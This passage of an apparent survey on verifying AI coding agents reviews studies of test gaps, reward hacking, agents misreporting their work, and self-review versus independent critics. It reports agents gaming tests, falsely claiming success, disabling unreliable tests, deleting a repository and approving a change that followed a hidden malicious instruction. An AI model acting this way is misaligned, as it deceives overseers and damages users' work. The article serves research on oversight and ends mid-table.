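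Gaps like these matter because one test can be the only check on an entire requirement. Of the 121 failed submissions to Zero2Repo, 95 passed at least 90% of the hidden tests, and one passed 387 of 388. If that one failed test were the one for ordinary users of the export, a program that scored 99.7% would leak the customer list. *GameASG-Bench* (2026) reports that nine combinations of model and harness passed between 97.7% and 99.6% of checks on the source code, but fully succeeded on only 14.9% to 55.3% of tasks.

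Tests can also be too strict. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, although software engineers had reviewed every task before the benchmark's release in 2024. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, with at least six engineers reviewing each task, and found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One suite imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so correct solutions that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked behavior that the description did not request. For example, the tests for one task covered three issues that a change to a mathematical function had fixed, but the description mentioned only one of them.

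OpenAI chose tasks that a model had struggled with, so the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark is probably lower. It is still at least about 16%, since 82 of the 500 tasks are flawed.

OpenAI's other reason was that the tasks and their solutions are public. Every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, so a pass may come partly from memory. OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but its later audit of that benchmark, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. In 9.4% of the tasks, the problem human reviewers named most often was low test coverage, which lets incomplete fixes pass.

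### Passing changes that maintainers would reject

Sound tests still leave out much of what a project's maintainers look for. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written pull requests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one. They would have rejected about half of the pull requests that passed the tests.

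That figure allows for inconsistency among the maintainers. METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% would score 50%. On this scale, the models' scores from maintainers averaged 24.2 percentage points below their scores from the tests.

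The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejection. Some changes had poor code quality, such as bad style or a failure to follow the project's standards. Some broke other parts of the code, and some did not solve the reported problem. Better tests might have caught many changes of the last two kinds. Tests of behavior cannot catch poor code quality, because badly organized code can behave correctly.

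The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and unlike human contributors, the agents could not revise their work after a review. METR therefore presents the result as a warning about how to read benchmark scores and makes no claim about a limit on what agents can do. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automated checks.

METR found little sign of tests that were too strict. Maintainers looked at changes that had failed the tests for 27 issues and found a wrongly rejected change for only one of those issues. This is compatible with OpenAI's result, because OpenAI counted tests that could reject a correct solution, whether or not they had done so, and looked only at tasks that a model often failed.

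### Spotify's verifiers and judge

Spotify uses agents to make changes across thousands of software components. The failure it considers most serious is a change that passes the automated tests but does the wrong thing, because reviewers can easily miss one among so many. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes a system that adds a judgment about the request to the tests:

1. The agent receives a prompt and edits the code. Other software handles tasks such as publishing the code and talking to users.
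2. The system selects verifiers according to what the component contains. A file named `pom.xml`, for example, activates the verifier for Maven, a tool that builds Java programs.
3. The verifiers format, build and test the code. The agent can call them through a single tool without knowing which ones will run. Many of them return only the most relevant error messages after a failure, and a very short message after a success.
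4. When the verifiers have finished, a model acting as judge compares the diff with the original prompt.
5. The system runs all the relevant checks again before the agent opens a pull request. If one fails, no pull request opens and the user gets an error message.

Spotify added the judge because some agents made changes nobody had requested, such as reorganizing code or disabling unreliable tests. The build and tests may well pass after such changes. Over thousands of sessions, the judge vetoed about a quarter, and the agent corrected course in about half of those, leaving roughly one session in eight with an unresolved veto.

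Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge when it published these figures, so some of the vetoes may have been false rejections. The figures also don't show how many wrong changes the judge let through. Still, the judge often vetoed work that had already been through the other verifiers, most commonly because the agent had gone beyond its instructions.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

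Agents sometimes pass tests without doing the task that the tests represent, which researchers call reward hacking. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) looked for this on 30 large programming tasks. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests used the same features in combination. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. With Claude Code, the difference between the two pass rates was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points. The larger gaps grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size.

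Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, but some of it must be ordinary failure, since an agent can honestly try to make features work together and fail. The gap is better evidence of how much visible tests overstate a program's quality than of how often agents cheat.

A smaller experiment shows that a high test score doesn't guarantee that an agent built what was asked. Ma and colleagues asked two agents to rebuild a data table as a reusable library, with 222 hidden tests that ran on a demonstration page. Eleven of the 12 runs with access to the tests scored 221 or 222, but in seven of the 12, parts of the library were missing or the page did not use them. Six runs without access scored only 148 to 189, but all the audited parts of the library were real, if unfinished.

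Ma and colleagues don't regard this as cheating, because the tests were fair and the agents had no access to the tests' code. Access to test results clearly helped the agents match the required behavior, but it also made a high score weaker evidence that the requested library existed. The experiment covers only one task, so it can't show how common the problem is.

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team at Alibaba trained a model with tests as the reward and then evaluated it on three versions of SWE-bench. On average, 28.57% of its attempts passed the tests but also triggered a monitor for forbidden shortcuts. When the team penalized such shortcuts during training, that rate fell to 0.56%, and the rate of passes without a detected shortcut rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. However, the team used the same monitor in training and evaluation, so any shortcuts it didn't detect would count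 as clean passes.

### Cheap, faithful and robust

The Qwen Team also offers a general argument about why checks fail. Nobody can directly measure whether a program does what its requester wants, so every check measures a substitute. That substitute is incomplete from the start, because requesters often cannot state all their expectations until they see one violated. Training makes this worse by reinforcing whatever passes, including behavior that passes only because of a weakness in the check. As the model improves, it finds more of these weaknesses.

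*The Verification Horizon* names three qualities that a check should have. It should be scalable, or cheap enough to run as often as training requires. It should be faithful, so that its verdict reflects much of what the requester wants. It should also be robust, so that its verdicts remain reliable on unusual inputs and against a model that is learning to satisfy it. The paper argues that most existing checks have only two:

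| Check | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Yes | No, they cover a thin layer of intent | Relatively |
| Model judge | Yes | Yes | No, a stronger model can exploit it |
| Expert review | No | Yes | Yes |

Some of these ratings look generous. The 28.57% rate from the same paper shows that tests are not very robust under training. Expert verdicts vary too, since the maintainers in METR's study rejected nearly a third of the human-written changes that their projects had already merged.

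The paper's evidence on model judges is harder to interpret. The team asked evaluator agents, which inspect a program and can run their own tests, to pick the best of up to four programs. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, picking correctly 70.4% of the time. But the team counted a pick as correct if that program passed the most tests, and they also argue that tests capture only a little of what people want. When a judge picked a different program, either the judge or the test-based ranking could have been wrong.

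No one has proved that a check with all three qualities is impossible. The paper cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no single procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given nontrivial property of behavior. But the theorem allows for checks that work on particular programs or that sometimes answer "unknown".

For narrow tasks, a check can come close to being quick to run, complete, and hard to fool. To check a program that sorts a list, it is enough to confirm that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. Using fresh lists each time makes this check hard to fool. A test confirming that an ordinary user cannot download the export comes close for that one criterion. Checking a whole request is harder because someone has to think of every criterion first.

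The argument also applies most strongly to training, where a model learns from a huge number of verdicts. A worker in an ordinary review loop usually doesn't learn permanently from its reviewer, but it can retry until it passes. In SpecBench, more attempts did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden tests, and in several settings they widened it.

The Qwen Team proposes combining several kinds of check and revising them as models improve. Spotify's verifiers and judge are a simple example of such a combination. Combining checks helps most when they make different mistakes. Spotify could measure whether its checks do by having people review a sample of the changes that passed both.

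## Self-checking compared with independent review

Self-review takes the least compute because the worker already has the request, the changed files and the test results in its context window. The worker also normally ends a run by reporting what it has done. A harness could rely on this report instead of using another reviewer, but records of real sessions show that it would often accept false claims.

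### What agents claim about their own work

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analyzed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. A model extracted the episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent did, and a second pass removed those that the conversation didn't support. In 22.58% of the remaining 16,118 episodes, the agent had misreported the status of its own work, for example by announcing that tests or a deployment had succeeded when they had not. Objections became rarer over time, but a growing share of them involved misreporting.

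Only 1,504 of the episodes were visibly resolved in the conversation. In 91.49% of these the agent corrected the problem after the developer objected, and in 2.99% it corrected itself. The second figure is probably too low, because a developer has little reason to object when an agent promptly fixes its own mistake. The study also misses every false report that nobody noticed.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 339 claims by agents with the records of what the agents had done. In each case, a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. Of these claims, 235 (69.3%) overstated the success of the work. In most of the 235, the agent either said a job was complete when an identifiable part was missing (110) or promised behavior under a condition that the code didn't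 handle (71). In another 56, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof that the feature worked.

An agent that wrongly reports success has often done real work. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the main repository, while the pull request it was supposed to update drew on a contributor's own copy. In another case, an agent tested a rebuilt plugin against a stand-in for the real program and said that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung as soon as the user tried it. The tests had passed in both cases, so a supervisor that checked only the test results would have accepted both reports.

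Because these cases all began with a user's complaint, they don't show how often reports are wrong. Yang and colleagues therefore also checked 435 reports from randomly chosen sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). Such a claim could be as minor as a wrong count of files, so 37% is not the share of tasks that failed.

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) used a narrower measure. They had coding agents build or improve other agents, then counted the final reports whose claims of completion were contradicted by the agent's own records. They found 6 among 42 reports on new agents and 3 among 19 on improved ones. None of the reports that admitted partial failure conflicted with the records. Based on this small sample, a supervisor can trust a report of failure more than a report of success.

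A separate model can catch many false claims by comparing the report with the record. Yang and colleagues built a detector from GPT-6 Astra and a list of error types they had seen. It found 86.98% of the false or unsupported claims in the random sample, and 90.93% of its flags were correct. When they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it found 59.71%, and 78.75% of its flags were correct. But a detector like this checks only whether the report matches the record. If the worker never tried the export as an ordinary user, an accurate report of its tests would still pass.

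### What the first studies found

If the worker's report is unreliable, the simplest remedy is to ask the worker to check its work. Two 2023 studies tested this on the models of the time.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested models by having them answer a question, review their answer, and then use the review to answer again, without any outside information. On 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 kept most of its answers to such problems, but when it changed one, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

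Earlier papers had reported gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues traced some of these gains to a stopping rule that ended the loop once the model's answer matched the known correct one. With this rule, GPT-4's score rose to 97.5%. The rule prevented the model from changing correct answers to wrong ones, but it required knowing the answers in advance.

Coding agents are better placed to check their own work because they can run their code. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) gave models short programming problems with tests. When a program failed, the model received the error message, explained the fault and wrote a repaired version. The researchers compared this with using the same number of attempts to write programs from scratch.

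The gains from self-repair were modest and sometimes absent. On one set of problems, having GPT-4 write ten programs and repair each failure once gave a pass rate 1.05 times that of fresh attempts alone. Writing two programs with ten repairs each gave 0.97 times the rate of fresh attempts. GPT-4's main weakness seemed to be diagnosing the faults. When human programmers explained the faults instead in a small trial, the share of repaired programs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%.

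These models are far weaker than current ones, so the numbers are no longer good evidence of what a coding agent can do, but the comparisons are still useful. A second look may help because it brings new evidence or merely because it adds computation, so a fair test has to compare it with other uses of the same computation.

### Four places to put a check

The fullest comparison with modern agents is the October 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues. They tried 17 arrangements with seven coding models on tasks from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of difficult jobs done through the command line, such as setting up a server. Automatic graders decided whether each run had succeeded. The arrangements fall into four layers according to when the harness steps in:

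| Layer | Trigger | Message to the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Initial instruction | The start of the run | When you finish, run the work the way people will really use it, read the output and fix what is wrong |
| Reminder | Each edit, or every third turn after the first edit, up to four times | You have made edits since you last ran anything, so run them before you continue |
| Completion gate | The worker replies without calling a tool, which normally ends the run | Re-read your changes, or run them, or keep working because the task is not complete |
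| Independent critic | The worker delivers its result | The critic's findings, if it objects |

In the first three layers, the worker does all the checking. The instruction and the reminders tell it that re-reading code and seeing nothing wrong is not evidence that the code is correct. The reminders address agents' habit of skipping checks. In ordinary runs on Terminal-Bench, Zhang and colleagues found that agents did a recognizable check after only 6.2% to 13.6% of their editing turns before editing again or ending the run.

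A completion gate sends one message and accepts the worker's next attempt to stop. In the harshest version, the harness tells the worker that "an automated verification pass has determined this task is NOT complete", although no such pass has taken place. The harness sends the message whether the work is right or wrong, without naming a defect. In some designs, the gate also triggers early, once the worker has used 80% of its time limit, to leave time for repairs.

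The critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, an inexpensive model from Alibaba. It worked in three steps:

1. It listed the requirements of the task and weighted them by importance. It also had to name the place where a solution that looked right could still be wrong.
2. It tested each requirement by running the delivered work, and worked out the expected answer independently of the worker's code. It could write temporary tests, but only in a separate folder.
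3. It gave a verdict. It could approve only if a test that it had run showed the requirement to be met. An ambiguous or inconclusive result counted as a failure.

After a critic objected, the harness accepted the worker's next delivery without another review. The four critic designs differed in whether the critic also examined the worker's own claims and whether it saw only the changes or the full record of the run.

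### Gains and costs

Without any of these additions, the workers solved an average of 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks. The table shows the average change in percentage points and the cost as a multiple of an ordinary run's cost.

| Arrangement | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Cost, Terminal-Bench | Cost, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the system prompt | +3.3 | +3.9 | 1.08 | 0.94 |
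| Instruction in the user's request | +1.2 | −1.1 | 1.03 | 0.93 |
| Reminders (three designs) | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90 to 1.12 | 0.85 to 0.89 |
| Early gate that asks for a recheck | +4.8 | +4.1 | 1.13 | 1.20 |
| Gates that reject the work (three designs) | +2.1 to +6.0 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.60 to 1.76 | 1.48 to 1.56 |
| Independent critic (four designs) | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13 to 1.25 | 1.00 to 1.04 |

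Adding five sentences to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness gives the model, cost almost nothing and helped on both benchmarks. The same sentences did worse when placed in the user's request. In a similar trial on two tasks in AgentSWE, Wang and colleagues told the worker to write extra test cases and run its product from end to end. The average score rose from 39.2 to 48.9 on one task and from 29.6 to 31.2 on the other, but with three runs per condition, both changes were within the normal variation between runs.

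On Terminal-Bench, at least 90% of the reminders that arrived as user messages after an edit led the worker to run a command within two turns. But the worker didn't always check the right thing. One task was to remove layout warnings from a document by swapping words for synonyms on an approved list. After its reminders, Kimi-K2.7-Code confirmed that the document compiled without warnings, then ended its work. It had used substitutions that the list didn't allow, and the run failed.

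Among the gates, the request to re-read the changes raised scores by less than one point on either benchmark, while the early rejection raised them by about six points on both. Rejection also led to more work, with the worker taking 12 to 19 further steps in the typical run, depending on the model, compared with 4 to 6 after a request to re-read.

The critic achieved similar or larger gains for much less money, partly because it costs less per token than six of the seven workers. The design also saves money, because the run ends when the critic approves, whereas a rejection gate sends back even correct work. A more expensive critic would narrow the difference in cost.

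Zhang and colleagues also had people compare the results of 18 visual and interactive tasks, such as games and 3D scenes, without knowing which arrangement had produced them. Each arrangement's score is the percentage of comparisons it won against an ordinary run minus the percentage it lost. The four critic designs scored between +13.2 and +23.8, while the instruction and the reminder both scored −3.2 and the early recheck +2.7. Much of the critics' lead comes from one worker, Qwen3.8-Max, which scored between +71.1 and +92.0 with a critic. The other six workers averaged roughly +4 to +13, which is much smaller but still better than they did by checking themselves.

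### One repair and one breakage

In one Terminal-Bench task, the worker, Qwen3.7-Max, had to rewrite a COBOL program in Python so that it produced exactly the same data files. The model wrote the new program, compared the two versions on valid and invalid transactions, and reported success.

The critic tried a transaction that pushed an account balance below zero. The COBOL program stored balances in a field with no room for a sign, so it dropped the minus and kept the digits. The Python version wrote the minus sign, which made its accounts file 103 bytes long instead of 102 and broke the fixed layout of the record. The critic reported the input and the difference between the files.

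The worker first reproduced the fault. It then changed how the program formats numbers, confirmed that the files matched, and passed the grader. In an ordinary run of the same task, the same model also reported success after making its own comparisons, but the grader found a mismatch in the accounts file. As with the CSV export, the worker had tested its program carefully, but only on the cases it had thought of.

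Extra checking can also do damage. Another task required a server that accepts code through Git, a version control system, and publishes two branches as web pages with specified text. Kimi-K2.7-Code built the server, tested the whole process and reported that it worked. A completion gate then prompted the model to run the server the way people would use it.

The worker obeyed by pushing test content to both published branches to see whether the pages would update, but it left that content in place. Its final report described the main page as containing the required text plus an extra word. This run failed, while an ordinary run restored the required text after testing and passed. Qwen3.7-Max had been told at the start to verify its work, but it failed the same task because it deleted the repository to prepare for another test and lost the component that published the pages.

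A worker that tests its own product usually has permission to change it, so the final check may break the product. A critic that keeps its tests in a temporary folder avoids much of this risk. In the Git task, though, a realistic test has to change the server, so a critic would need a copy of the server or a reliable way to restore it.

### How far the results carry

Zhang and colleagues recommend a separate, inexpensive critic and advise against asking the worker to check itself at the end. The first recommendation has better support.

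The study uses small subsets of larger benchmarks. For Terminal-Bench, the researchers ran four of the seven models on all 89 tasks, then chose 31, aiming for a balance of tasks the models usually solved, sometimes solved and usually failed. For SWE-bench Verified, they started with 30 of the 500 tasks and adjusted the set after seeing how the workers did without help. This selection makes improvements and regressions easier to see, but the average gain would differ on a normal mix of work and would be close to zero on tasks the worker always solves.

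On SWE-bench Verified, the best critic design gained 6.6 points and the early rejection gate gained 6.2. Seven models each attempted about 30 tasks three times, so the difference amounts to two or three runs out of roughly 600, which is too few to mean much. The gate costs about 50% more than an ordinary run, so the critic is still better value, but the SWE-bench results do not show that it finds more problems.

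The gains also varied widely between workers. The critic design that gained an average of 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified added 17.2 for Kimi-K2.7-Code and nothing for Qwen3.7-Max or GLM-5.2. On Terminal-Bench, the same design lowered Kimi's score by 1.2 points. Without Kimi, the four critic designs would average gains of between 1.9 and 4.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, and the early rejection gate would average 6.7. It would be unfair to judge a method without the model it helps most, but the recalculated averages show how much the results depend on Kimi.

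The Terminal-Bench results support the critic more clearly. The best design there raised the scores of all seven workers, by 4.8 to 15.5 points, whereas the early rejection gate did not improve two of them. The lowest critic figure, +5.9 points, may be too low, because Zhang and colleagues measured that design from a starting point of 56.8% instead of the common 55.1%. Measured from 55.1%, its gain would be 7.6 points.

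### Fresh context, a different model or more work

Unlike a self-checking worker, an independent critic starts with a fresh context, is a different model, and adds computation. Zhang and colleagues used the same critic throughout, and it was never the same model as the worker, so their results cannot show which of these differences produced the gain.

Reviewing code in a new session may help because it removes the most obvious sign of who wrote the code. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate an action as safer and more correct when it appears to be their own, and that the bias is strongest for output they have just generated. In one setting, the bias made a model five times more likely to approve a code change that had followed a malicious instruction hidden in the model's input.

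A direct test found a much smaller effect. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. The same model reviewed them either in the original session or in a new session that contained only the finished piece. Song scored the reviews by F1, which ranges from 0 to 100% and is high only if a reviewer finds most of the errors and raises few mistaken objections.

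| Review by the same model | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, in the original session | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Again, in the original session | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| Once, in a new session | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |

The review in the new session was clearly better than a second review in the old session, although the two also differed in language. It was not significantly better than a single review in the old session. It found no more of the errors than the single review did, and its small lead came from raising fewer objections that matched none of them.

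That conclusion is fragile. Song left out one of the three runs of the single self-review because its records looked unreliable, and including it would have given the new session a significant lead. Song also planted the errors, so the model was not checking its own mistakes. If the faulty reasoning behind a worker's mistakes also keeps it from noticing them, a test with planted errors would not reveal the problem.

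The evidence on using a different model is also mixed. A follow-up study, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), tested models from other developers on the same pieces. GPT-5.4 did not score significantly better or worse than Claude in a new session, though the two found partly different errors. One review by each model found more errors than two reviews by Claude, but not significantly more than two by GPT-5.4. A reviewer's ability may therefore matter as much as its difference from the worker.

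More computation explains some of the gain. The rejection gate uses the same model in the same session and adds no new information, so its six-point gain must come from the worker's additional effort. For example, one Terminal-Bench task required a pattern that finds dates on lines that also contain an internet address. The worker, MiniMax-M2.5, wrote a pattern that worked only when the date came after the address. In one run, the critic tried a line with the date first and reported the failure. In another, the worker received only the rejection message, wrote more tests and found the same mistake without being told what it was.

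Where the extra work goes also matters, because the gates that reject the worker's output cost more than a critic and gained less on Terminal-Bench. When Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers to mathematics problems, the copies reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses, while a majority vote among nine separate answers reached 88.2%. Programs are harder to put to a vote, but a harness could run the worker twice and have a model choose the better result. None of the 17 arrangements included this, so it is still unknown whether review is the best use of the money.

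The critic's instructions may also have contributed to the gain. The critic had to write a weighted list of requirements, test each one and calculate the answer independently, while the gates sent the worker a few sentences at most. No arrangement gave the critic's full instructions to the worker or to a fresh copy of the worker's model. If those instructions and a new session account for most of the gain, a second call to the same model would be enough, without a second supplier.

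## Which model should review which

Xiang and colleagues observe that developers increasingly use two coding agents together, with one writing a draft and the other reviewing it. The usual argument for choosing a different model as the reviewer runs as follows:

1. Models make mistakes in their code and fail to notice them.
2. One model's mistakes resemble each other, so a second copy of the worker tends to miss what the worker missed.
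3. A different model makes and misses different mistakes.
4. A different model therefore catches more of the worker's mistakes than a second copy would.

There is good evidence that models overlook their own mistakes, and some evidence that different models overlook different ones. This supports using a different model as the reviewer only if that model is also good at reviewing. In the experiments so far, the reviewer's ability seems to matter at least as much as its difference from the model that wrote the code.

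### Mistakes that models overlook

*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 212 pairs of changes to open-source projects. In each pair, the first change completed a task but introduced a defect, and the second repaired it, a median of 88 days later. The agents received only the first task. On average, eleven models completed it in 60.7% of cases, but they completed it and avoided the defect in only 14.8%. Claude Opus 5 did best, at 24.5%.

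When five of the models received a description of a defect, they fixed it in 91.2% of cases.

Having a model review its own work helped somewhat. After Claude Opus 5 reviewed its finished work, the share of tasks it completed without the defect rose from 24.5% to 35.8%. However, the share it completed with or without the defect fell from 77.8% to 68.4%, because some of its repairs broke the original feature. GPT-5.6 Sol showed the same pattern, with a larger drop in completed tasks. Patel and colleagues did not try a different model as the reviewer.

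Newer models also make mistakes that a reviewer could find. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organization. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

### Shared and separate blind spots

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a model to miss its own mistakes when it reviews its own code. A writer and a reviewer from the same model family share an architecture, training data and a reward signal, so they are likely to fail on the same cases. A second reviewer adds little if it misses the same mistakes as the first.

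Song measured the overlap between two reviews of the same work as the share of their combined findings that appeared in both. Two reviews by Claude in separate new sessions overlapped by 52.2% on average. A Claude review overlapped by 46.1% with a GPT-5.4 review and by 36.5% with a review by the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Changing the model changed the findings, but part of the drop may reflect how many errors each reviewer found, since a weak reviewer that finds little will overlap less with any other.

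Models from different developers also make some of the same mistakes. Song cites an analysis by Kim and colleagues (2025) of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Most of the questions were multiple choice, so the 60% figure may not carry over to code review. If errors in code review also become more correlated as models improve, mixing developers will help less.

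Models from different companies can share a blind spot. All eleven models in Patel and colleagues' benchmark, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, failed a task that required changing the order of two steps in a Python library. Users of the library often supplied a generator, an object whose values a program can read only once. In the new order, the library read the values twice and got nothing the second time. A one-line change that stored the values would have prevented this.

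By contrast, *Unreliable in Practice?* (Campos, 2026) found that error types varied strongly between models in 86,726 AI-written programs that failed to compile or crashed. But a harness can detect these failures by running the program, and the study doesn't show whether models also differ in the subtler mistakes that need a reviewer.

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five models as reviewers on 150 code samples and concluded that they largely detect the same bugs. Adding a second model's findings to those of Claude Haiku 4.5 lowered the F1 score, because the second model contributed false alarms and few new bugs. But the paper's counts can also be read as showing that the choice of reviewer often mattered, since in 76 samples, about half, some models found something and others found nothing. All five models found something in 55 of the remaining samples, and none did in the other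 19.

### What a second review adds

In Song's test on 150 planted errors, one review by each model found more errors than two by Claude, but not clearly more than two by GPT-5.4. In the main comparison, one Claude review in a new session found 56 errors and one GPT-5.4 review found 64. Both reviews found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two Claude reviews together found 64 (42.7%), which is 14 percentage points lower.

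On the 29 pieces of work for which all the sessions succeeded, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors, and the mixed pair found 82. Two GPT-5.4 reviews therefore gave most of the mixed pair's improvement over two Claude reviews.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. Claude found 56, 37 and 29 errors in its three runs, and the main comparison used its best run. In that run, Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English, but the automatic scoring relied partly on Korean keywords, so Claude's score may be too low.

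A weak reviewer from another developer did not help. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 score of 24.0% when it received both the work and the original request, slightly below the 27.1% Claude scored when reviewing its own work in the original session. A different model also has its own gaps in knowledge. A keyword search linked 187 of 1,995 false alarms by the GPT and Gemini reviewers to such gaps, and in 136 of these the reviewer objected that a feature or tool did not exist.

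The results also depended on the kind of work. On the ten pieces of code, Claude scored 40.7% in a new session and GPT-5.4 scored 37.2% at best. On the ten technical tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored 42.1% and Claude scored 24.5%. Song did not test these differences for significance. Based on these scores, a team that writes code has less reason to change models than a team that writes documentation.

### Claude and GPT-5.5 in every combination

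Xiang and colleagues tested every pairing of two models that developers often use together, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The models worked on 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark drawn from recent programming contests. Each problem needs a single Python program, which hidden tests check.

The writer received the problem and wrote a draft. In four of the six conditions, a reviewer then received the problem and the draft, looked for mistakes, and submitted a final program, which could be the unchanged draft. The reviewer could not run code, and there was only one round of review. Each reviewer worked on the same drafts that the writer had submitted alone, so every fix and regression came from the review.

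| Writer | Reviewer | Passed | Fixes | Regressions | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | – | – | $0.19 | 39 s |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.31 | 68 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.44 | 112 s |
| Claude | None | 91.4% | – | – | $0.23 | 86 s |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.39 | 136 s |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.38 | 118 s |

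Both reviewers made statistically significant improvements to GPT-5.5's drafts. Claude's review of its own drafts changed nothing overall, and GPT-5.5's review of Claude's drafts made them significantly worse.

Xiang and colleagues also compared the two mixed pairings directly. Of the tasks on which their results differed, 13 passed with GPT-5.5 writing and Claude reviewing, and 5 passed with the roles reversed. This difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.14). The experiment therefore shows that Claude's review helped GPT-5.5 and that GPT-5.5's review hurt Claude, but it does not show that either order produces better final programs.

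Some fixes had little to do with finding bugs. In one, Claude removed formatting marks that had kept the test program from reading a draft. In one regression, GPT-5.5 replaced a working method of calculating a moving median with a new one that failed the tests. After reading a selection of cases, Xiang and colleagues had the impression that GPT-5.5 tended to start over when unsure, while Claude tended to repair one part. They did not count how often either happened. They suggest asking the reviewer to decide whether the draft needs changing before it writes anything.

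### Strength or difference

Being a different model from the one that wrote the draft was not enough to make a reviewer useful. GPT-5.5's drafts gained six more tasks from Claude's review than from a second pass by GPT-5.5, but Claude's drafts lost ten tasks under GPT-5.5's review and none under Claude's. Claude alone had failed ten tasks, and each reviewer fixed three of them, but GPT-5.5 broke more of the working programs.

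A simpler explanation is that Claude was better at these problems. When Claude reviewed, 89.7% or 91.4% of the programs passed, depending on which model had written the draft. When GPT-5.5 reviewed, 84.5% or 82.8% passed. With either reviewer, changing the draft's author changed the pass rate by less than two percentage points. The reviewer submitted a complete program, so it could in effect solve the problem again.

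Working alone, Claude passed 106 tasks at $0.23 per task. When it reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts, it passed 104, and the pair cost $0.44 per task. On these problems, a developer with access to both models would have done best to let Claude write the program and skip the review.

The comparison is also uneven. Of Claude's drafts, 10 failed and 106 worked, while 33 of GPT-5.5's failed and 83 worked. A reviewer of constant quality would look worse on Claude's drafts because it would have fewer failures to fix and more working programs to break. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the pairing from this imbalance. Song's results have a similar problem, since GPT-5.4 was a different model from the writer and may also have been a better reviewer. To separate these two effects, an experiment would need equally capable models from different developers, as well as stronger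 and weaker models from the same developer.

The exact pass rates apply to two older models and short contest problems. In a real project, a reviewer usually sees a change to a large codebase and can often run the tests, which might prevent some of the regressions.

### When a weaker model can review a stronger one

Always using the strongest model as the reviewer would be expensive, and the strongest worker would have no better model to review it. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, therefore asked when an older or smaller model can reliably judge the work of a better one. They concluded that this depends on "groundability", meaning whether an independent check, such as a test, can settle the dispute.

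In one of their cases, Django, a framework for building websites, had to reject any value other than true or false in one kind of query. An agent added a condition that accepted only values in the list `(True, False)`, along with a test. The code still accepted the number 1, because Python treats 1 as equal to `True`. A reviewer might read that line many times without noticing the mistake, but a single test with the value 1 would expose it.

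In the main experiment, six models judged 122 changes that GPT-5.4 had made to real Python projects. Ninety of the changes were defective. The models first received organized but unchecked notes on each change, including which requirements it seemed to cover and what might be missing. Then they received the results of the project's official tests. The table shows the percentage of changes each model rejected.

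| Reviewer | Notes: defective | Notes: correct | Test results: defective | Test results: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
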